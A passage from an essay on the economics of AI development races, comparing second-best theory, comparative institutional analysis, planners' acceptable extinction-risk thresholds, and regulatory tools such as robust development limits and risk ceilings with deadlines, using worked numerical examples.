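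In his 1977 theory of the third best, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that officials who know too little to calculate the cross terms should follow the first-best rule when they don't know in which direction the second best lies. Suppose the loss from a policy equals the square of its distance from the second best, which is equally likely to lie one unit above or below the first-best setting. An official who chooses the first-best setting loses 1 for certain, while one who guesses a direction and moves one unit loses either 0 or 4, which is 2 on average.

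According to Lipsey, economists have often cited this argument to support first-best rules in an imperfect world, and Australia's Productivity Commission took a similar view in a 2008 report. Lipsey objects that Ng starts from an economy at its first-best optimum and adds one distortion. Real officials start from a policy some distance from the first best, in an economy full of distortions. If they don't know whether the second best lies above or below their current policy, then by Ng's own reasoning they should leave that policy unchanged.

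The same arithmetic supports both Lipsey and Ng because each centers the official's uncertainty on a different policy. An official who has good reason to think the second best is near the planner's solution should move toward that solution, but ignorance alone is not a reason to do so. Lipsey also doubts Ng's assumption that losses always grow faster with distance. Raising a tax on peanuts, for instance, can do no further damage once nobody buys them. If losses don't follow Ng's assumption, even the argument for leaving policy alone can fail.

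In Gan's model of two countries, the leader knows more than Ng's official: that its rival is racing, and that its own best research share is between the common rule's 0.06 percent and the 50 percent it uses in a race. It could therefore safely make a small move from either extreme toward the other, though it wouldn't know how far to go. It would have no reason to adopt the common rule unilaterally as a default.

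In his 2007 reflections, Lipsey concludes that economists can't calculate either the first-best or the second-best optimum for a real economy, because no model includes enough of the ways markets depart from the ideal. When companies invent new technologies under deep uncertainty, he argues, nobody can even define the efficient use of resources until the results are known. He recommends improving particular policies in particular situations, using models, evidence and "large doses of judgment". His advice allows partial steps in AI policy, provided that officials study the rivals who won't take them.

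### The facts that decide whether a step helps

In the careful-and-careless example, slowing down reduces the total risk if

p × (r − r′) > (p − p′) × (q − r′).

The careful lab's chance of finishing first is p before it slows down and p′ afterward. Its risk of disaster falls from r to r′, and q is the rival's risk. The left side is the reduction in risk from safer work by the lab most likely to win, and the right side is the increase in risk from letting the more dangerous rival win more often. For the full slowdown, the reduction is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points and the increase is 0.2 × 26 = 5.2 points, so total risk rises by 0.4 points.

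The size of the careful lab's lead determines how much a delay lowers its chance of finishing first. If the lab were so far ahead that the full slowdown lowered that chance only from 80 to 75 percent, the total risk would fall to 10.5 percent. If the delay halved the chance to 40 percent, the total risk would rise to 19.6 percent. Companies' release dates give some evidence about their leads, though secret internal models make that evidence less reliable.

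Whether slowing down does harm also depends on how careless the rival is. With the original numbers, the full slowdown does harm only if the rival's risk is above 28 percent. A lab with an equally careful competitor has much less reason to fear losing first place, even if its managers doubt it. Outside evaluators could help by comparing the two labs' safety work.

A rival's response can also change the result. In the careful-and-careless example, the slowdown raises the risk to 14.4 percent if the rival ignores it, but the risk is 5.6 percent if the rival slows down too. A lab could get some evidence of how its rival would respond by trying a small, visible slowdown that it can reverse. A lab with a comfortable lead would give up little by trying this, but its rival might respond differently to a larger slowdown.

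The timing of a delay matters most when a pursuer is gaining on the leader. Gan's results favor slowing down early, before systems are very dangerous, rather than near the end. But they also depend on whether the first very advanced AI would end the danger from all the others, and no government can test that before such a system exists.

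## The case that the optimum misleads, and what could replace it

If a step toward the planner's optimum can raise the danger, critics can reasonably ask why anyone should compute it. Their case goes like this:

1. Nobody can put the optimum into effect.
2. Governments and companies can therefore choose only among partial changes.
3. A partial change that comes closer to the optimum is not always better.
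4. So knowing the optimum doesn't help anyone choose.

Economists argued about the first two claims in the 1960s, when they disagreed over how to judge markets. Philosophers have since argued about the other two, mostly in debates about whether reformers need a picture of a perfectly just society.

### Ideal norms and real institutions

In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), Ronald Coase objected to economists who compared the market with an ideal world and recommended whatever policy seemed to close the gap. He advised them to start from the existing situation, work out all the effects of a proposed change, and ask whether the result would be better overall.

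In 1969, Harold Demsetz criticized what he called the "nirvana approach", which compares "an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2021). He wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he was responding to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets invest too little in research. Demsetz argued that a flaw in the market doesn't show that a government would do better.

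The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) lists the three fallacies that Demsetz thought this approach encouraged: "the grass is always greener", "the free lunch" and "people could be different". An economist writing about AI could easily commit all three. They might show that labs race and conclude that a regulator would choose a better pace. They might leave out the cost of inspectors, which in Gan's example of a pause between two countries eventually uses up everything the countries gain. Or they might assume that executives and presidents will stop wanting to win.

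In practice, someone has to write a common rule. If the labs write it themselves, they may face problems under competition law. Gan notes that the US Justice Department judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting case by case, and that the regular meetings planned under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns. If a government writes the rule, the largest labs will lobby over it. Demsetz would compare the race with these two arrangements rather than with the planner's optimum.

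Demsetz's advice is hard to follow, even for Demsetz. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, points out that Demsetz's famous paper on property rights, published two years before his attack on the nirvana approach, "exemplifies perfectly" that approach. Cole objects that Demsetz analyzed one institution while claiming to compare several.

The claim that nobody can enact the optimum is also a political forecast, and it could be wrong. In the four-actor example, a 1-point tariff from each member is enough to keep all four actors in a treaty at the planner's speed. The real race also has few leading actors, although their reasons to cheat are much stronger.

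### Choosing without knowing the best option

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that people can compare two options without knowing the best one. They can tell which of two mountains is higher without having heard of Everest. He added that knowing the best option may not help them rank the others. Someone who prefers red wine to white may like a mixture of the two least, even though the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is.

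The careful-and-careless example has the same structure. When the careful lab slows to its first-best speed and its rival doesn't, their speeds are closer to the planner's choice than if neither had slowed, but the total risk is higher. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "fallacy of approximation" for the mistake of inferring that most of a package is good because the complete package is best. He still thinks a theory of justice can be true even if people will never live up to it.

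Closeness to the optimum works as a guide if economists measure it in welfare. In the four-actor example, a common speed limit of 8 closes 75 percent of the gap between the race and the optimum, while a treaty between two actors closes 28 percent, and the speed limit is the better policy. But an economist could rank the two policies by their totals, 64 and 48.9 points, without computing the planner's 72. Sen's argument therefore makes the maximum unnecessary for this comparison, but the comparison still needs the welfare function that produced both totals. Coase's test needs one too, because someone has to decide what goes into the total before economists can judge which policy is "better in total".

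### Reasons to keep a distant target

John Rawls held that reformers need an ideal to give their efforts an aim. In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), the philosopher A. John Simmons defended this view against Sen. He argued that knowing which of two reforms would bring more justice settles the choice only if both are equally good routes to the ideal, because a reform that helps now may block a better one later.

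The four-actor example shows when this matters. Suppose inspections reduce each actor's score by 1 point a year and at first achieve nothing, so the total falls from 40 to 36. A treaty between two actors would raise the total to 48.9 immediately but rule out a wider treaty. With inspections in place, talks among all four actors might produce an agreement on the planner's speed from the second year, for a yearly total of 68 after subtracting the points lost to inspections. If the talks fail, the actors drop the inspections and race. Over two years, inspections beat the two-actor treaty only if the talks have more than a 78 percent chance of success. The threshold falls to about 37 percent when the comparison covers ten years.

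Someone who looked only at the next year would choose the smaller treaty and might lose the larger one. Sen could reply, correctly, that this is still a comparison of two options, each lasting ten years. But one of those options includes the planner's outcome, so the comparison requires knowing what that outcome is worth and how likely it is to be reached. None of the planner's calculations provides that probability.

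Hinsch (2011) makes a more modest defense of ideals against Sen. He writes that a perfectly just society may never be possible, but that a theory of one can still help us judge how well or badly people are doing and guide decisions that fall short of it.

Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), compared reform to climbing in a landscape where height stands for justice, and argued that a target helps only when the landscape is moderately rugged. On a single smooth slope, people can reach the top by going uphill, without knowing where it is. If neighboring points have unrelated heights, knowing where the top is doesn't help people choose their next step. Gaus added that people know much less about distant societies than about ones similar to their own, so they may give up a sure improvement for an ideal that turns out to be wrong.

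In Gan's calibration, the best policy depends heavily on how productive safety research is assumed to be. If it were 10 percent more productive than he assumes, the value of another month's delay would change by only 2 percent at the racing pace but fall by 33 percent at the pace of the common rule. When he varies that productivity from three-quarters to twice its baseline, the best common research share ranges from 0.01 to 1.96 percent of computing power. The risk under the rule varies much less, from 7.4 to 3.5 percent. The model is therefore more useful for estimating what cooperation could achieve than for setting a legal limit.

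Carroll's *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View* builds on work by Gaus and Keith Hankins to argue that defenders of a target underestimate how hard it is to find both the target and the route to it. He thinks disagreement about ideals is a problem only because it makes ideals harder to know. This seems too narrow for AI, because countries and companies would still want different things even if they all knew the danger.

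### Disagreement about the danger and whose welfare counts

Every calculation of the optimum needs a probability of catastrophe, and informed people disagree widely about that probability. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) cite a 2023 study of experts and forecasters in which the 75th percentile of the estimates for extreme AI risks was about 100 times the 25th.

Much smaller disagreements are enough to change the optimum. With γ = 2, Jones's planner runs the AI for 4.5 years if the hazard is 1 percent a year and never runs it if the hazard is 2 percent. If one person believes the first figure and another believes the second, a planner who averages their beliefs runs the AI for 11 months, and one who gives the pessimist twice as much weight never runs it.

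One response is to leave the probabilities aside and do whatever everyone prefers. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed in 2004 why this can fail, using the example of a duel. Two men agree to fight because each is confident of winning, so their agreement rests on beliefs that can't both be right.

An AI race can be such a duel. Suppose the winner gets 100 points and the loser gets −60, while a treaty gives both countries 40. If each country thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each expects 68 points from racing and prefers that to the treaty. But only one can win, so the race always produces a total of 40 points, compared with 80 under the treaty. A planner who followed their unanimous preference would choose the worse outcome.

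Support for a pause can be just as misleading. A leading country might sign because it expects the pause to hold, and a follower because it expects to catch up in secret. Their agreement would not show that the pause was a good idea.

Gilboa and his co-authors proposed that a planner should defer to unanimous preferences only when everybody agrees on the relevant probabilities. Under standard assumptions about rational choice, this makes the planner's utility a weighted sum of people's utilities and the planner's probabilities a weighted average of theirs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and the Jones example shows how much depends on them. Negishi weights would provide an answer for income by preserving today's distribution, but preserving it is also a choice.

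People also disagree about how to count those who don't exist yet. In Jones's model, the planner accepts up to a 30 percent risk of extinction if AI brings infinite growth and halves the death rate. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) changes how the planner values population and instead assumes that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The highest acceptable risk is then 52 percent if every additional person adds the same amount of welfare, 36 percent if welfare rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent under a more cautious formula.

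A planner who gives every additional person equal weight will accept any risk if the population grows fast enough, which could happen if digital minds count as people. The 36 percent figure also depends on the unit of population. Harsimony set the starting population to 1, which removes a term from the welfare sum. Removing it wouldn't affect a choice between two futures with people in them, but it changes how much risk the planner accepts because extinction still counts as zero.

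Parties that disagree about the optimum can still agree on which direction to move. Gan's common rule allows labs to use 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research if the race carries a 75 percent risk, and 0.72 percent if it carries a 25 percent risk. Racing labs use 50 percent in both cases. Two regulators who held these different estimates of the risk would therefore both support a cut to 0.72 percent, and would disagree only about whether to cut further.

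### When a tolerable risk becomes a licence

A lab could cite a planner's risk limit to defend its plans, but the argument would be wrong for several reasons. At γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, Jones's planner accepts a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent, so a lab that put its own risk at 4 percent could claim that even a benevolent planner would let it proceed.

Most importantly, the planner shares out the gains. In Jones's calculation, even infinite consumption for everyone raises the value of the future only from 325 to 350 years of today's consumption per person. If 1 percent of people received infinite consumption and everybody else gained nothing, the average would rise to 325.25, and the planner would accept a risk of only 0.08 percent.

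The limit also covers only a single gamble. If three labs each took an independent 4.9 percent risk, the total risk would be 14 percent, and ten such gambles would bring it to about 40 percent. Harsimony raises this problem too, and notes that the accepted risk has to shrink quickly over time for humanity to survive a long series of such decisions.

Finally, at a risk of 4.9 percent, the planner is indifferent between taking the gamble and never having AI. But a lab can usually also wait. If two more years of safety work cut the risk from 4 to 2 percent, the lower risk would be worth nearly 7 years of consumption per person. If consumption grew by 2 percent a year in the meantime, the planner would give up a little over one year of consumption by waiting, and so would wait.

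Harsimony's post shows how tempting the argument is. By Harsimony's count, the median published estimate of the risk was 25 percent, which is below three of the four limits above. Harsimony asks whether the planner would then accept going ahead "as-is", and suggests in a footnote that people who want faster AI development could argue this way. But the post assumes that society can decide collectively, which Harsimony calls "a big if". The post is a blogger's thought experiment and is not evidence that any lab has used the argument.

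Others could cite a planner's limit against the labs. Growiec and Prettner put the limit at 0.28 percent in their preferred case, so a lab that relied on Jones would have to explain why it chose his model over theirs. Economists could make misuse harder by publishing each limit with the assumed division of the gains and the number of gambles it covers.

### Methods that start from real actors

Several methods avoid the assumption that someone controls every actor. Most of them still need at least part of the planner's welfare function.

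| Method | What it does without | Welfare judgment it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum for an existing actor | Control over rivals | A full welfare function for that actor |
| Marginal reform | Knowledge of the best policy | Weights for different people's gains and losses |
| Political standard at least cost | An estimate of the benefits | The choice of the standard |
| Robust limit | Knowledge of what the developer will learn or wants | The regulator's full welfare function |
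| Risk ceiling with a deadline | A price for catastrophe | The choice of both limits |

A government can compute the best policy for the actors it controls, taking its rivals' responses into account. Gan did this for a country whose rival keeps racing, and found a pace between that of the race and that of the common rule. The result depends on how the government predicts its rival will act and on whose welfare it counts. In the four-actor example, a government that controls one actor should choose a speed of 6 if it cares about all four actors equally, and 10 if it cares only about its own. If four governments each used this method for only their own citizens, they would end up in the race equilibrium.

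Marginal reform analysis looks for small improvements to existing policy. Ehtisham Ahmad and Nicholas Stern developed it in 1984 for India's taxes on goods. For each good i, they calculated the welfare lost when the government raises one more rupee by taxing it:

λᵢ = (sum over households of βʰxᵢʰ) / (∂R/∂tᵢ).

Here xᵢʰ is how much of good i household h buys, βʰ is the weight on an extra rupee for that household, and ∂R/∂tᵢ is the revenue from a slightly higher tax. If λ is higher for bread than for cars, the government can increase welfare with the same revenue by lowering the tax on bread and raising the tax on cars. To do this, it needs to know how people respond to small changes from today's taxes, but it doesn't need to know the best tax system.

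An AI regulator could compare safety measures in the same way. In Gan's model, delaying all three labs by a month lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points, and raising their safety share from 5 to 10 percent lowers it by 7.5 points, even after the labs respond by racing faster. If the delay cost $20 billion and the extra safety research $30 billion (both invented figures), each percentage point of risk reduction would cost about $9 billion through delay and $4 billion through safety research. The regulator can rank the two measures without putting a value on extinction, because both reduce the same risk, but it needs that value to decide whether either is worth the money.

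Small steps can also lead to the second best. In the careful-and-careless example, the careful lab's slowdown initially lowers total risk at a rate of 4.8 points per unit. The rate falls to 2.6 points after a quarter of a unit and to zero after 0.49 units, where a lab that kept measuring would stop. But nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe after each step, and testing only small changes would miss a better outcome that requires a large joint change, such as a treaty.

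William Baumol and Wallace Oates proposed in 1971 that governments stop trying to calculate the optimal level of pollution. Voters and officials would choose an acceptable standard, and the government would adjust a uniform charge until polluters met it. This achieves the standard at the lowest cost because every polluter cuts back until cutting another unit would cost as much as the charge.

Suppose two labs would choose speeds of 8 and 12, and each loses d²/2 points when it slows by d. The government wants the total to fall from 20 to 12. If it limits each lab to 6, the labs lose 2 + 18 = 20 points from slowing. If it instead charges 4 points per unit of speed, both labs slow by 4 and lose 8 + 8 = 16 points from slowing. The government doesn't need to know what either lab gains from speed, since it can raise the charge until the total reaches 12.

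Finding the charge by trial and error is reasonable for a polluted river, but not if one mistake could be fatal. The charge also treats each unit of speed as equally dangerous. It leaves the faster lab with 8 of the 12 units, which would be a poor outcome if that lab were also the more careless one.

A political standard can also permit more risk than it appears to. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's example of capping each company's existential risk at 1 percent a month. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would create a total risk of about 42 percent.

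### Limits for a developer that knows more than the regulator

A developer learns about its technology as it works, and the regulator may not know what the developer has learned or could learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that gives the regulator the best worst-case result across everything the developer might learn. The rule they find combines a fixed fee for entering development with a hard limit on how far development may go.

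Further development is untaxed up to the limit, so a developer that gets bad news has no financial reason to ignore it. The limit guards against "weak optimism", in which the developer is just hopeful enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would stop. This is a danger with rare disasters because every month without one makes the technology look safer. Under a tax that rises steadily with development, weak optimism can lead to arbitrarily large losses.

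As an invented example, suppose the technology is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, developing it to level l gives both the developer and the public 10l points. If it is bad, the developer loses l² and the public loses 3l². Before anyone learns anything, the developer expects 5l − l²/2 and the public expects 5l − 1.5l². Koh and Sanguanmoo's formula sets the limit where the sum of the two, 10l − 2l², is highest, at a level of 2.5. The fee takes the developer's whole expected gain at that level, about 9.4 points. If the public's loss in the bad case doubles to 6l², the limit falls to about 1.4.

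The limit therefore depends on how the regulator values harm and on a probability that the regulator and the developer are assumed to share at the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the result to a regulator that doesn't know the developer's preferences, but the regulator still has to know its own. The rule can also be too strict. If the developer has strong evidence that the technology is safe, both sides would gain from going past the limit, but a regulator that hasn't seen the evidence can't tell whether the developer is strongly or only weakly optimistic.

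In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn by waiting as well as by developing. The best guarantee is now a cap that the regulator revises as it learns. The regulator works out how far it would go if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and forbids the developer to go further. The developer may go slower. In their model this never leaves the regulator worse off, because the developer wants development more than the regulator does and holds back only with good reason.

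In a version with a finite number of technology levels, this cap is also the only robust rule that a regulator would never later want to replace. That matters for governments that can't bind their successors. But the cap is itself a planner's optimum, computed for one regulator and one developer. Neither paper includes a rival that could take the lead while the developer waits.

### A risk ceiling with a deadline

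Gan's paper on ceilings and deadlines deals with rivals indirectly. A regulator promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is.

The ceiling in Gan's example is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, using the final system would by itself be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, even a lab that uses all its computing power for safety needs 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive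 as he assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

Gan also constructs a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, during which its computing power quadruples. It can then follow the original development path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In the worst case it covers, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. They get nothing until development ends after 30 months. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed level, Gan's results don't show whether both promises can be kept.

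If safety research were less productive than assumed, a regulator could still keep risk under the ceiling by dropping the deadline, but the delay would grow quickly. In Gan's simulations, it is 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Under rules that fix how labs divide their computing power, the dates stay the same and the risk varies. One such rule gives 7.7 percent to capability research and 25 percent to safety. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the risk by 5.4 points because the lab would spend longer with dangerous systems.

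Gan assumes that the lab obeys and that assessors can measure the hazard. Gan also represents the rival only as a deadline, so the rival doesn't react to anything the lab does. A regulator doesn't need a welfare function to check whether the two promises are compatible, but the check takes the ceiling and the deadline as given.

Choosing among policies that keep both promises also takes a judgment about welfare. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the policy with a full year of safety research leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and gives up 13 percent of five years' services. The policy of this type with the smallest loss of services starts with 7.5 months of safety research, leaves an 8 percent risk and gives up 4.1 percent. Gan does not convert risk into lost services, so the regulator has to decide whether lowering the risk by 6 percentage points is worth giving up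 about 9 percent more of those services.
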